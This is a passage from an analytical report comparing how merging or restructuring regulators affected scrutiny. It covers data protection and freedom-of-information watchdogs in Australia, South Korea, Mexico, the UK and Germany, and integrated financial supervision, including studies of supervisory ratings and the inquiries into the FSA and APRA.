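These figures fit the idea that separate commissioners help. But the new arrangement started more than halfway through the year in which the improvement began, and the government had first refilled the FOI post in 2021. The totals also don't show how carefully staff considered each case.

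The outlook for privacy complaints is less encouraging. In February 2026 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, wrote that the office was unlikely to make much progress on a new complaint for six to twelve months, according to iTnews' *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"*. The office received 3,295 privacy complaints in 2024–25, roughly the same as the year before, so a surge doesn't explain the wait. The wait is partly deliberate, because Kind wants to concentrate on harms that affect many people. She said that some complaints don't merit an investigation even if they might establish a breach of the law. Nous Group had recommended a shift in that direction. If the shift works, the office will do less casework and more of the scrutiny that casework tends to crowd out, but people with valid individual complaints will lose out.

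### South Korea takes enforcement away from ministries

The Canadian and Australian debates concerned watchdogs that were already independent, but in South Korea the government itself held much of the power to enforce data protection law. The interior ministry, the communications commission and the financial services commission each had part of it, while the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) was an advisory committee under the president. In August 2020 the PIPC took over these functions and became an independent body with control over its own organisation, staff and budget, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Appoints 7 Non-Standing Members... Completes Committee Formation*.

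The gain in independence is hard to separate from the merger here, because it depended partly on the merger. A ministry that enforces data protection law has to investigate other ministries and sometimes itself. If Parliament had made the old committee independent but left enforcement powers with the ministries, it would have had little to enforce.

The reform also avoided some of the usual loss of expertise, because people who had handled these cases before could keep handling them at the new commission. The commission took staff from the interior ministry and the communications commission along with their duties, and recruited from other ministries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Officially Launched as Ministerial-Level Agency on the 5th*.

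However, the law that created the new commission gave it a second purpose. Parliament had amended the Personal Information Protection Act earlier in 2020 to reconcile the protection of personal data with its use by business and government. The PIPC's first chairman said in his inaugural speech, reported by The Asia Business Daily, that it had to balance the two. A year later, the commission counted wider use of pseudonymised data among its achievements, according to The Asia Business Daily's *1st Anniversary Press Conference of the Personal Information Protection Commission*. (Pseudonymised data has names and other direct identifiers replaced, so that researchers and companies can use it with less risk to the people concerned.) The reform stopped ministries from enforcing the law against themselves, but it added another conflict of interest, because a body that promotes the use of data may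 be slower to restrict it. Carrigan's work on American agencies suggests that this second kind of conflict does real harm, though some rules on safe use also protect people.

The number of inspections that officials began on their own initiative, in the ministries before 2020 and in the commission afterwards, would be a better measure of scrutiny than fines. The size of a fine depends on the legal maximum and on how serious that year's breaches are, so comparing fines would reveal little about the merger's effect. One very large leak can produce a record fine in a year when the regulator did nothing unusual to find it.

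The commission's later staffing decisions suggest that it needed more capacity for this kind of work. In December 2025, more than five years after the merger, it announced a seven-member division to look for risks before data leaks. It also announced seven more staff, six of them investigators, to deal with breaches and disputes (MLex, *South Korea regulator creates privacy-incident prevention unit, expands investigator ranks*, 2025). It cited larger and more complex cases.

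### Mexico moves appeals into the executive

Mexico's reform replaced an independent regulator with a body inside a ministry. Since 2014 an autonomous institute, INAI, had overseen both access to information and data protection. A constitutional reform in late 2024 abolished it in the name of "organic simplification". The law of 20 March 2025 (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025) made a new body, Transparencia para el Pueblo (Transparency for the People), the federal authority. It is part of the Anti-Corruption and Good Governance Secretariat.

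"Simplification" is a misleading word for a reform that took Mexico from one national institute and 32 local bodies to more than 270 authorities, by the count of Fundar (2026), a Mexican research organisation. The federal executive absorbed its watchdog, while for everybody else the reform was closer to splitting the watchdog up. Transparencia para el Pueblo hears appeals against the federal executive, and internal comptrollers in Congress hear appeals against Congress. According to INE (2025), the electoral institute, which deals with political parties, had received 84 appeals about access to information and 8 about data protection by 18 December 2025. Its staff will get little practice in data protection from so few cases.

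INAI was keeping up with demand before the reform. It received 17,909 appeals between 1 January and 23 October 2024, about 422 a week, and was resolving about 420 a week, Olivera reported for the news agency NotiPress.

ARTICLE 19's *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026) compares the eight months before and after the change, using data from the national platform for requesting documents.

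| | August 2024 – March 2025 | April – November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 582,415 | 451,082 |
| Requests dismissed | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Complaints about responses | 31,416 | 14,319 |
| Complaints dismissed | 2,311 (7%) | 3,573 (25%) |

Requests fell by more than a fifth and complaints by more than half, while the authorities dismissed a much larger share of the complaints they received. Dismissing a complaint here means refusing to consider it, for example because it arrived late, without judging whether it was justified.

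ARTICLE 19 acknowledges that the platform's data are unreliable. Another of its tables shows 33,927 complaints before the change and 24,677 after it, a fall of only 27%. By that count, the share dismissed still doubled, from about 7% to 14%. The new law also suspended appeals for 90 days, about a third of the second period, and INAI was already facing abolition during much of the first. Some people may have stopped complaining because they expected to lose, and others because they didn't know where to complain.

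The share of requests that officials refused by classifying information as reserved rose only slightly, from 0.35% to 0.39%, although the new law had increased the grounds for doing so from 13 to 17. ARTICLE 19 opposes the reform and has gone to court over it, but it deserves some credit for publishing this figure, which doesn't help its case.

The rulings on appeals look worse than the requests. Sustaita (2026) reports in *Tribunal obliga a LitioMx a transparentar información que clasificó como reservada* that, according to a group of investigative journalists, only 2.4% of appeals now end in the applicant's favour. Vanguardia's *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos* (2026) reports that Congress's comptrollers had received 275 appeals by August 2026 and resolved 125, without reversing any response in a citizen's favour. Even a 2.4% success rate would have produced about three wins.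 It would be surprising if Congress had been right all 125 times, but a fair comparison would need the success rate of similar appeals under INAI.

Applicants can still go to court. The news outlet Primera Plana Digital did so after LitioMx, the state lithium company, classified information about its projects until 2031, citing national security. After four months of litigation, Sustaita reports, the company handed over 401 pages, which showed that it had spent nothing directly on exploring for or producing lithium in 2025. This was a success for scrutiny, but most people who want a document from a ministry won't spend four months in court to get it.

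Courts can also be slow. ARTICLE 19 challenged the new law in May 2025. A judge accepted the case, then suspended it the day after the Anti-Corruption Secretariat asked him to. A different court took it up in August and held a hearing in February 2026, but had not announced a ruling by mid-April.

Less is known about data protection in companies. In September 2026 the secretariat announced that it had found somebody on Telegram offering 12.9 million personal records, apparently from call centres, and had obtained a sample of 13,000. Ramírez (2026), in *12.9 millones de datos están a la venta*, complains that the law puts duties on companies but supervision is lacking. Even so, the discovery shows that a ministry can look for faults in the private sector, where it has less to lose than when somebody asks for the ministry's own files.

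INAI's autonomy hadn't fully protected it either. Three vacant commissioners' posts had earlier left it without a quorum, and it stopped ruling on cases for months until the Supreme Court allowed it to resume (Mexico News Daily, *Supreme Court revives transparency agency after months of inactivity*).

### A British board and a German plan

The UK recently restructured its data protection regulator without merging it with another body. On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission replaced the ICO, to which ministers had once considered giving the camera and biometrics commissioners' work. The law used to give all the ICO's powers to one person, the Information Commissioner, but they now belong to a board that makes decisions collectively. The regulator's role, responsibilities and powers have not changed, and it still covers both data protection and freedom of information, according to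 DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

A board should cope better with vacancies than a single commissioner. The new commission opened with an interim chief executive, seven non-executive members and no permanent chair, but it could take decisions from the first day. The Biometrics Commissioner's office could not do so while the commissioner's post was vacant. A board can also include people with different kinds of expertise, which may help a body with a wide mandate.

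The disadvantage of a board is that each member can point to a collective decision, whereas everybody knew whom to blame if the Information Commissioner ignored a scandal. La Forest thought that a commissioner's personal prominence helped to persuade officials, and a board may lose some of that influence unless its chair becomes well known. Because the regulator's powers and duties haven't changed, the UK may eventually provide better evidence about the effects of structure than most countries do, as long as the budget stays about the same.

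Germany's federal data protection commissioner has also been responsible for freedom of information since 2006, but authorities in the 16 states supervise most private companies' data protection. In their 2025 coalition agreement, the CDU, CSU and SPD said they aimed to concentrate responsibility for data protection in the federal commissioner's office, and left the details to later legislation.

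With a single supervisor, a company with branches in several states wouldn't face different interpretations of the same rules. But the German state authorities are already independent, so centralising their work wouldn't bring the main benefit that South Korea gained. It would also remove the chance for one authority to pursue a problem that another has missed. The federal office would preserve more local knowledge if it kept staff in the states, which would depend on funding as much as on law.

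### Which differences go with stronger scrutiny?

Independence from the organisations under scrutiny matters most in these cases, though four countries are too few to separate its effect from those of other changes. Most of the evidence comes from Mexico, where the decline was sharpest and where bodies now judge appeals against the institutions they belong to. South Korea moved in the opposite direction, but its new commission gained staff, duties and an amended law at the same time. The evidence from Canada is a careful judge's forecast, because the merger he advised against didn't take place.

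Unfilled posts can weaken a legally independent authority without any change to the law. Vacancies stopped or slowed work at Mexico's INAI and Australia's OAIC while both kept their legal status.

Merging explains less than either side in the debate would expect. Australia has had the same merged office since 2010, but its freedom-of-information backlog grew for about eight years and then began to shrink, so the merger can't explain both trends.

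Separate commissioners probably help, although the Australian figures are only suggestive. One advantage is that neglect is easier to see. Anyone could count the years that Australia's FOI post stood empty, but if a single head had given FOI less attention, outsiders would have had to infer it from the backlog.

Australia's regulator still had a backlog even though its budget more than quadrupled in a decade. Much of the increase came with new duties, and temporary funding makes it hard to recruit and keep experienced investigators. Scrutiny seems to depend on how much permanent funding is left for investigations after staff have dealt with the complaints the law requires them to consider.

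The effect of an office's powers is the hardest to judge from these cases, but Canada's provinces could be a good test. In 2005 the commissions in five provinces could order a public body to release a document, while those in the others could only recommend it. Every province had one office for both privacy and access, so comparing how often applicants got their documents would show the effect of these powers better than any of the national reforms can.

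## Do countries with a single financial supervisor supervise better?

The data protection cases came from too few countries to isolate the effect of a merger. Finance offers far more cases, because governments began merging their financial supervisors in the 1980s and economists have since compared supervisory systems across dozens of countries. Countries with one supervisor for the whole financial sector are rated somewhat better at supervising insurers and securities firms. They are also rated better at supervising banks, but most of that advantage disappears after adjusting for their greater wealth.

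### Three ways to watch one company

A financial group may take deposits, sell life insurance and trade shares for its clients. Prudential supervision means checking that such a group can survive losses, and conduct supervision means checking that it treats customers and markets fairly.

Under supervision by sector, separate bodies watch a financial group's bank, insurance business and share trading. An integrated supervisor watches all three. Under the "twin peaks" system, one body checks whether the whole group can survive losses, and another checks whether it treats people fairly.

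The main argument for integration is that a financial group can move risks to wherever the rules are weakest. Suppose a group has made a loan of 100 million. If its bank holds the loan, the banking supervisor requires 8 million of the owners' money as a cushion against losses, but if its insurance business holds it, the insurance supervisor requires only 5 million. Moving the loan to the insurance business frees 3 million, although the loan is as risky as before. Each sector supervisor sees a business that obeys its rules. An integrated supervisor, or the prudential body under twin peaks, would see the loan move, but it couldn't do much to stop this if the law still set different requirements for the two businesses.

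*Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2006) is the most detailed comparison of how well different supervisory systems work. Of the countries it lists, about a third had a single prudential supervisor for all three sectors at the end of 2004, about two fifths had a separate supervisor for each, and the rest had merged two of the three. It counts twin peaks countries as integrated because they have only one prudential supervisor.

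### Marks out of 120

Since 1999 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have assessed whether countries meet international standards for supervising banks, insurers and securities markets. The banking standard has 25 principles, on matters such as the supervisor's independence, the capital that banks must hold and on-site inspection. Assessors grade the country on each principle from 1 (non-compliant) to 4 (compliant). Čihák and Podpiera, who worked at the IMF, added up the grades for each of 65 countries. They counted the first principle as six, so each country has 30 grades and a total between 30 and 120.

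Twelve of the 65 countries had an integrated supervisor when the assessors visited, mostly between 2000 and 2002. These countries averaged about 101 points, compared with 87 for the others. But the twelve also tended to be richer and to have better regulation of all kinds, so the two economists compared the groups again after adjusting for those differences.

| What the comparison allows for | Lead of integrated supervisors, in points | Standard error |
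|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| General quality of regulation | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Income per person | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Both | 4.8 | 4.9 |

As a rule of thumb, a lead should be about twice its standard error to count as more than luck. The first figure is well above that threshold, and the last two are well below it. The remaining 4.7 points equal about a sixth of a grade on each principle. Given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 or 5 points to a gain of 14. So the study found no clear benefit for banking supervision, but with only twelve integrated supervisors it couldn't rule out a fairly large benefit or a small harm.

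For insurance and securities, Čihák and Podpiera had assessments of 36 countries. They divided each sector's standard into four parts and averaged the grades within each part. The table shows how far integrated supervisors lead, in grades on the 1-to-4 scale, after adjusting for income per person.

| Part of the standard | Banking | Insurance | Securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's aims, independence and powers | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
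| Prudential rules | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.42* |
| Supervisory practice | 0.13 | 0.36** | 0.14 |
| Market integrity and consumer protection | 0.06 | 0.42* | 0.34* |

*One asterisk marks significance at the 10% level and two at the 5% level.*

All twelve estimates are positive, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of integration. Only four are statistically significant, three of them only at the 10% level. If integration made no difference, about one estimate in ten would still reach that level by chance.

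The supervisory practice row, which includes inspection, reporting and enforcement, is the most relevant to scrutiny. Its insurance figure, a lead of 0.36, is the strongest result in the table. A country would gain roughly that much by moving one principle in three up a grade, which seems worthwhile. The figures for banks and securities firms are much smaller and could easily be due to chance.

The two economists also tested whether integration was associated with more even quality across the three sectors. For each country, they divided the standard deviation of the three scores by their average. A country that scores 3.3 for banking, 3.0 for securities and 2.7 for insurance has a ratio of 0.10. Integration was associated with a ratio about 0.04 lower, which in this example would correspond to scores of roughly 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8. The difference was clearest for supervisory practice.

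Integrated supervisors scored no worse than others on banking, usually the sector with the longest tradition of supervision, and somewhat better on insurance and securities. People who worry about expertise dilution would expect a different pattern, in which a merger makes quality even by lowering the best supervisor to the level of the worst. Čihák and Podpiera thought integration might improve the regulation of insurance and securities without affecting that of banks, but they warned that their estimates show only correlation, not causation.

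*Integrated financial supervision* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2008) later extended the comparison to 84 countries. Countries with more integrated supervision again had better supervision of insurance and securities and more consistency across sectors. Whether the supervisor was inside or outside the central bank made no significant difference, which matters because a central bank that also supervises the whole financial sector is very powerful.

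The larger study also found "some support" for twin peaks over other forms of integration. In Sohn and Vyshnevskyi (2017), which used data on 143 countries from 2004 to 2011, twin peaks was also associated with more efficient and stable financial institutions. This would fit Carrigan's finding that conflicting duties do more harm than broad ones, since a supervisor worried about a bank's survival may not want to fine it for cheating its customers. However, the strength of this evidence depends on how many countries had twin peaks, not on the size of the whole sample, and in 2006 Čihák and Podpiera named only Australia and the Netherlands as examples. If only two or three countries use a system and they happen to be well run, the system will look good whether or not it helps.

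### One employer, different rulebooks

Merging supervisors doesn't merge the rules they apply. In a World Bank paper, *International survey of integrated financial sector supervision*, de Luna Martinez and Rose (2003) asked 15 countries with integrated supervisors how far they had harmonised their rules and practices across sectors. Most had made only limited progress. Fewer than half of the agencies had powers broad enough to be what the survey calls "mega-supervisors". So in many of these countries, the loan in the earlier example could probably still have moved from the bank to the insurer, even though a single supervisor oversaw both.

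This weakens the case for integration less than it seems to. Nearly all the countries thought they had brought the supervision of banks and securities firms closer together than that of banks and insurers, which face different risks. Banks mostly get into trouble because of their assets, such as loans that borrowers don't repay, while the main danger for insurers is their liabilities, because claims may be higher than expected. Using identical rules for both would be a mistake, so some of the missing harmonisation is due to specialists doing different jobs.

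The survey also doesn't contradict the finding of greater consistency. Čihák and Podpiera measured how well each sector's supervision met that sector's own standard, and a supervisor can apply two different rulebooks equally well. But the survey suggests that common rules weren't the main reason for the better insurance marks, which may have come from better inspectors, shared data or stronger management, or from whatever made these countries merge their supervisors. The agencies reported on themselves in the survey and had little reason to play down their progress.

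### Did the banks do any better?

Good marks matter only if supervision achieves something, so other researchers have looked at the banks themselves. But their studies often compare countries that have one *banking* supervisor with countries that have several, such as the United States. A country with one banking supervisor and a separate insurance supervisor counts as "single" in these studies, even though its system isn't integrated.

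*A Cross-Country Analysis of the Bank Supervisory Framework and Bank Performance* (Barth, Nolle and colleagues, 2002) examined the profits of more than 2,300 banks in 55 countries. It allowed for each bank's finances, the state of the economy, the structure of the banking market and several kinds of regulation. Banks with a single banking supervisor made higher profits. Profits never differed significantly according to whether that supervisor also covered insurers or securities firms, a comparison closer to the question about mergers.

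They then repeated the analysis with another published description of who supervised banks in each country, and the benefit of a single supervisor disappeared. The two sources disagreed about nine countries, including Canada, France and Japan. In France, for example, central bank officials took part in the supervisor's deliberations but weren't directly responsible for supervision, so the country could reasonably be counted as having one supervisor or two. Because the result depends on how these nine countries are classified, it gives a minister little guidance. The benefit also disappeared when the researchers counted deposit insurers as supervisors.

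Profit is also a strange measure of supervision, because a lax supervisor may let banks take risks that pay well for years. Barth, Dopico and colleagues (2002), in *Bank Safety and Soundness and the Structure of Bank Supervision*, used better measures for 70 countries. Banks with several supervisors tended to have less of their owners' money to absorb losses and a higher risk of running short of cash. Barth and colleagues thought this was consistent with a "competition in laxity", in which supervisors relax their standards to attract banks. They again found little connection between having several supervisors and bank profits.

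This is evidence against having rival supervisors for the same kind of firm, at least where firms can choose between them. A police force can't choose its inspector, so the finding is hard to apply to bodies that oversee the state. It also depends on the twelve countries with several banking supervisors, a mixed group that included the United States, Rwanda and Belarus. Čihák and Podpiera list three of the twelve, Australia, South Korea and Latvia, as having had an integrated supervisor since 1997 or 1998. Both classifications could be defensible, because an integrated supervisor may share banking supervision with another body. But the same country can then count as evidence for opposite arrangements in the two literatures.

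*Integrated Financial Supervision and its Implications for Banking Sector Stability* (Hussain, 2009), an undergraduate thesis at New York University, came closer to testing integration across sectors. Countries with a single supervisor had had very few systemic banking crises, but they were also highly developed. The thesis found that having a single supervisor had no effect on banking sector performance, though greater integration was weakly associated with a smaller share of bad loans. The banking marks follow roughly the same pattern, in that countries with a single supervisor appear to have a large advantage, but little of it can be confidently credited to the supervisor's structure.

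### The crisis of 2008 as a test

Several studies before 2007 found weak evidence that unified supervision made finance more stable, according to Bocconi University's *Financial supervision and central banking improvements which backfired*. The financial crisis then gave researchers a more demanding test of supervision than an assessor's visit.

In *The economic crisis*, Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013) compared how well the economies of 102 countries withstood 2008 and 2009. They measured consolidation with the type of index economists use for market concentration, which adds up the squares of each body's share of the work. One supervisor with all the work scores 1, while three with a third each score one third. Countries with more consolidated supervision were less resilient. In the 2011 version of the research, also titled *The Economic Crisis*, they explored whether separate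 institutions for individual firms and the financial system as a whole would provide better checks and balances.

Doumpos, Gaganis and Pasiouras (2015), in *Central bank independence, financial supervision structure and bank soundness*, got the opposite result. They followed a large sample of commercial banks from 2000 to 2011 and found that unified supervision appeared to soften the effects of the crisis on banks' soundness. The power of the supervisor and the size of the bank also seemed to matter.

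Both results can be right, because a country's banks may survive while its exports collapse. The soundness of its banks is the better test of a supervisor, since a banking supervisor can influence banks' bad loans much more than foreign demand for cars.

Another reason to be careful with the negative result is that the same study found that countries with better supervisory governance, meaning more independent and accountable supervisors, were also less resilient. It would be odd if accountability had made the recession worse. More likely, countries with large, sophisticated financial sectors tended to have well-governed supervisors and were also more exposed to a crisis that began in American finance. These countries also tended to merge their supervisors, so the same explanation could apply to consolidation. If so, the differences between countries make integrated supervisors look better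 than they are in the studies of compliance and worse than they are in the studies of the crisis.

### Which came first?

*Institutional structures of financial sector supervision, their drivers and emerging benchmark models* (Melecky and Podpiera, 2012) studied 98 high- and middle-income countries over about a decade and found that they tended to integrate their supervisors as they became richer and their public governance improved. A later version, *Institutional structures of financial sector supervision, their drivers and historical benchmarks*, found that more financially developed countries also integrated more. A government that is improving its whole civil service would probably score better on supervision even if it did not merge its supervisors.

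Allowing for income removes some of this problem, but it can't deal with reverse causation, in which good supervision leads to a merger. In an invented example, Arvonia and Belmark are equally rich countries, each with three financial supervisors in 1997. Arvonia's supervisors would score 100 out of 120. Their heads trust one another and already share data, so when the minister suggests a merger in 1998, nobody objects much. Belmark's supervisors would score 85. They quarrel, each has a minister to protect it, and a proposed merger fails.

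In 2001, the assessors give Arvonia, which has a merged supervisor, 99 points and Belmark 88. Arvonia's mark has fallen by 1 point since 1997, while Belmark's has risen by 3. If the two marks would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the merger lowered Arvonia's mark by 4 points. A researcher who has only the 2001 marks may well credit the merger for Arvonia's 11-point lead, since Arvonia is no richer than Belmark.

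Bad supervision could also lead countries to merge their supervisors. Sweden created its integrated supervisor in 1991, a year after a banking crisis began there. A researcher who counted crises in countries with integrated supervisors would include that one, although the merger can't have caused it.

Another weakness is that the marks measure rules as well as practice. An assessor can read a law that requires inspections and confirm that inspectors visit insurers every year, but it is much harder to tell whether the inspectors would notice that an insurer had underestimated its future claims. According to VoxEU's *Should Europe reconsider its supervisory governance?*, 11 of the 15 countries with the highest ratings for supervisory governance, including the top five, suffered severely in the crisis. Those ratings measured independence and accountability rather than compliance with the three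 standards. But they suggest, as with the OECD's scores for regulators' independence, that good formal arrangements don't guarantee that supervisors will find problems.

### Following countries through a change

The best way to avoid these problems is to measure the same countries before and after a merger. Čihák and Podpiera used one assessment per country, so they could do this for staff numbers but not for the marks. Between 1996 and 2003, supervisory staff grew by an average of 23% in the 61 countries with data, and by 16% in the 14 of them that merged their supervisors between 1998 and 2002. Countries varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance, and a separate comparison of staffing levels also found no significant reduction.

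Mergers may still produce savings that these figures miss, because the figures leave out support staff, where one would expect the easiest savings, and some merged supervisors took on new duties. The figures are somewhat reassuring about scrutiny, since merging countries weren't generally cutting inspectors. But an agency can lose the people who know insurance best without any change in its headcount.

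More recent research uses a 2014 change in European banking supervision, when the Single Supervisory Mechanism moved responsibility for the largest banks in participating countries from national supervisors to the European Central Bank. *Banking Supervisory Architecture and Sovereign Risk* (Cuadros-Solas, Salvador and Suárez, 2023) uses data on 31 European countries from 2011 to 2018 to compare how credit ratings changed in countries that joined and in countries that kept national supervision. This is the same calculation as for Arvonia and Belmark.

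Government credit ratings improved more in the countries that joined. The average probability of a top rating from the agency Fitch rose from about 4% to 14%, and the results for Moody's and S&P were similar. The effect was stronger where law enforcement and public institutions were weaker. Banks under the European supervisor also became more stable than those under national ones, which is a more direct sign of better supervision than a government's credit rating.

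This design accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as some having always had better civil servants, but is less able to account for other changes that affected only one group. The European Central Bank began buying large amounts of eurozone government bonds in 2015, which would also have made lending to those governments look safer. The researchers controlled for economic conditions and changes in banking rules, and found similar results using market prices for insurance against default, but those prices would respond to the bond purchases too.

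The European reform also combined supervisors of the same kind of firm across borders. Banking specialists didn't have to supervise insurers, so the reform provides little evidence about whether mergers dilute expertise. It may provide more evidence about independence, since a supervisor in Frankfurt has less reason than a national one to protect a country's favourite bank. The same method could be used to study a merger of banking and insurance supervisors if somebody had tested how well each found faults before the merger.

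## What do particular mergers of financial supervisors show about expertise and attention?

Inquiries into failed firms can show how inspectors in a merged supervisor spent their time, which cross-country averages can't capture. The investigators read the supervisor's minutes, letters and staff lists. But nobody orders an inquiry into an insurer that survived, so these inquiries mostly describe merged bodies at their worst. Britain and Australia each held such inquiries some years after a merger. In the United States, two economists instead measured what happened to banks when their lenient supervisor disappeared.

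### Eight meetings in 31 months

The British government created the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 1997 by renaming an investment regulator. Over the next few years, the FSA took over supervision of banks from the Bank of England, and of insurers, building societies and investment firms from several other bodies. It handled both prudential and conduct supervision, so it had to judge whether a global bank could survive a crisis and whether a small broker was selling suitable pensions.

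The FSA's first major embarrassment was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing in financial markets. Those markets froze in August 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings in September, and the government nationalised the bank the following February. The FSA's internal auditors reviewed how their colleagues had supervised the bank since January 2005. They found that the team responsible did not mainly supervise banks, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Key meetings also went unrecorded, and senior managers were not involved enough, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*.

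The Financial Services Authority (FSA) report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) states that Northern Rock's supervisors held only eight regular meetings with the bank in 31 months, while the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had 83 in three years. Responsibility for Northern Rock passed between three departments, each with a different head. In 2006 the FSA lengthened the interval between Northern Rock's full risk assessments to three years.

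The merger made it possible to assign a bank to a team that mostly worked on other industries, a mistake only a body that supervises several industries can make. It doesn't explain why nobody took minutes. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that the supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard but said it was impossible to judge whether this affected the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The FSA's board doubted that better supervision would have saved the bank (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*). Both had an interest in reaching these conclusions. Supervisors couldn't have unfrozen the markets in 2007, but in 2005 they could have pressed the bank to depend less on those markets.

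### Who was watching RBS?

RBS was a much larger failure. It had 226,400 employees in more than 50 countries at the end of 2007, and the government put £45.5 billion into it to prevent a collapse. The FSA's report records how many people supervised it.

| Date | Staff on the RBS team |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 |
| October 2006 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 7 |
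| June 2011 | 23 |

The figures for 2007 and 2008 are half the size of a joint team, because in February 2007 the FSA put the supervisors of RBS and Barclays under one manager. It wanted "fewer, better staff", and the joint team had 12 people. That spring both banks began bidding for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, so the same 12 people had to deal with both bidders in a huge takeover battle. One of them covered both banks' investment banking. That person left in September 2007, and a colleague did the work on top of existing duties until the FSA found a replacement at the end of April 2008. RBS won the takeover in the meantime, and the acquisition played a significant part in the bank's failure.

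Senior managers told the investigators that the team supervising RBS was strong and experienced, if stretched. But the Financial Services Authority (FSA) concluded that its front-line teams had not developed enough skill in judging banks' capital, funding and loans. It partly blamed combining prudential and conduct work in such small teams. Specialists elsewhere in the FSA could help, but only if someone on the team noticed an issue to ask them about.

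From 2004 one of the FSA's main priorities was Treating Customers Fairly, a conduct programme that required banks to prove with extensive paperwork that they considered customers at every stage of a product's life. The programme took up a lot of the RBS team's time and influenced how supervisors judged the bank's managers. Supervisors tended to regard executives as competent if those executives engaged well with the programme and with Basel II, a new set of international capital rules that was the FSA's other main priority. They could therefore rate an executive as competent who was leading the bank into a disastrous takeover.

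The FSA's board paid little more attention to whether banks were safe. Investigators went through its minutes from January 2006 to July 2007 and counted the items that concerned the prudential side of banking:

| Items before the board | Total | On banks' prudential risks or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Major topics | 61 | 1 |
| Items in the chief executive's report | 110 | 1 |
| Items from the director in charge of retail markets | 229 | 5 |

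That is 7 items out of 400, or less than 2%. Even this overstates the board's attention to risk. Three of the five items in the last row concerned European rules. In the other two, on the bids for ABN AMRO, the board discussed how to divide responsibility with the Dutch central bank. The minutes were brief, and some board members recalled informal conversations about risks to the banking system, which they had thought manageable. Still, a prudential supervisor whose board had no conduct business could hardly have divided its agenda this way.

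### Light touch or divided attention?

British ministers in those years wanted light supervision, which could explain the FSA's failures even if the merger played no part. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, promised businesses "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The same month Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that the FSA was impeding business. Its chairman wrote back to reassure him, and mentioned that only six people supervised HSBC, another of the largest British banks. According to the FSA, any proposal for much tougher supervision before the summer of 2007 would almost certainly have drawn complaints that it would damage London as a financial centre.

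This explains why the supervisory teams were so small, but it explains less convincingly how they spent their time. Ministers disliked regulatory burdens, and Treating Customers Fairly was a considerable one. The FSA pursued it anyway, after a series of scandals over pensions, mortgages and investments that firms had sold to unsuitable customers. If conduct and prudential supervision had belonged to separate bodies, these scandals would have taken up the conduct supervisor's time but not the prudential supervisor's.

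However, a separate prudential supervisor might have used the extra time badly. Basel II was prudential work, and checking banks' models for it occupied a very significant share of the FSA's specialists in 2006 and 2007, yet this did nothing to make RBS safer in the crisis. Regulators and central bankers around the world believed that financial innovation had made banking more stable. The Bank of England also had failures when it supervised banks, including the collapses of BCCI in 1991 and Barings in 1995.

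Supervisors sometimes noticed a danger and decided not to act. In 2005 the RBS team worried about the bank's lending on commercial property and considered capping its commercial lending. They decided that growth was a matter for the bank's board and asked for better stress tests instead. They also showed RBS's chief executive a draft of their letter to the board and accepted two changes that may have softened it. Neither decision resulted from a lack of time.

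After the crisis, while the FSA was still a single body, it increased the RBS team to 23 people. A merged supervisor can evidently staff its bank supervision properly, which suggests that the merger was not the main cause of the small teams. But the FSA had warned that attention would drift away from prudential risks in calm periods, and the years after 2008 were not calm enough to test whether it had fixed this.

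The FSA's criticism of its own structure deserves some skepticism. The government had decided in 2010 to break it up, and blaming the combined mandate supported that decision. Its chairman, Adair Turner, had arrived only in September 2008 and was mostly criticising other people's choices. The staff numbers and the count of board items are stronger evidence. Politics and a mistaken theory of finance were probably the main reasons supervision was light, but the merger made it easy for conduct work to take up much of the limited supervision there was.

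In 2009 the FSA's board considered a smaller remedy, giving prudential and conduct matters a sub-board each. The government chose the twin peaks model instead, and in 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replaced the FSA. UK Parliament's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* records that a parliamentary committee saw "early encouraging signs" at the prudential body. This is weak evidence, because the committee was writing before that body had formally opened.

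### Australia's lost insurance specialists

Australia's merger is a better test of what happens to expertise, because conduct supervision stayed in a separate body. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) opened on 1 July 1998 to supervise banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds. It combined the Insurance and Superannuation Commission, the Reserve Bank's banking supervisors and nine smaller bodies. It did only prudential work, so a mis-selling scandal was not supposed to dominate its work.

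APRA took integration further than most merged supervisors. *The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, HIH and the NAB (A)* (Padula, 2005), a teaching case based partly on interviews, describes how APRA organised supervisors by the complexity of the firms they watched instead of by industry, so an analyst might work on an insurer one day and a bank the next. Tom Karp, who ran the division for large groups, said that most integrated supervisors abroad "just put the different sectors together under one roof". APRA wanted people who could understand a financial group as a whole.

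It lost many of the people who could have taught the others about insurance. The insurance commission had its headquarters in Canberra, and APRA put its head office in Sydney. One of its later leaders gave the figures in Super Review's *Rebuilding after the inferno* (2005). The predecessor bodies had about 550 people in supervision and related support work. By March 2001 APRA had fewer than 400, and only 45% of the staff who had transferred to it were still there, which means at most about 250 people with experience of the old agencies. The same account says that APRA lost its "critical mass" of general insurance experience. (General insurance covers risks such as fires and accidents, as opposed to life insurance.)

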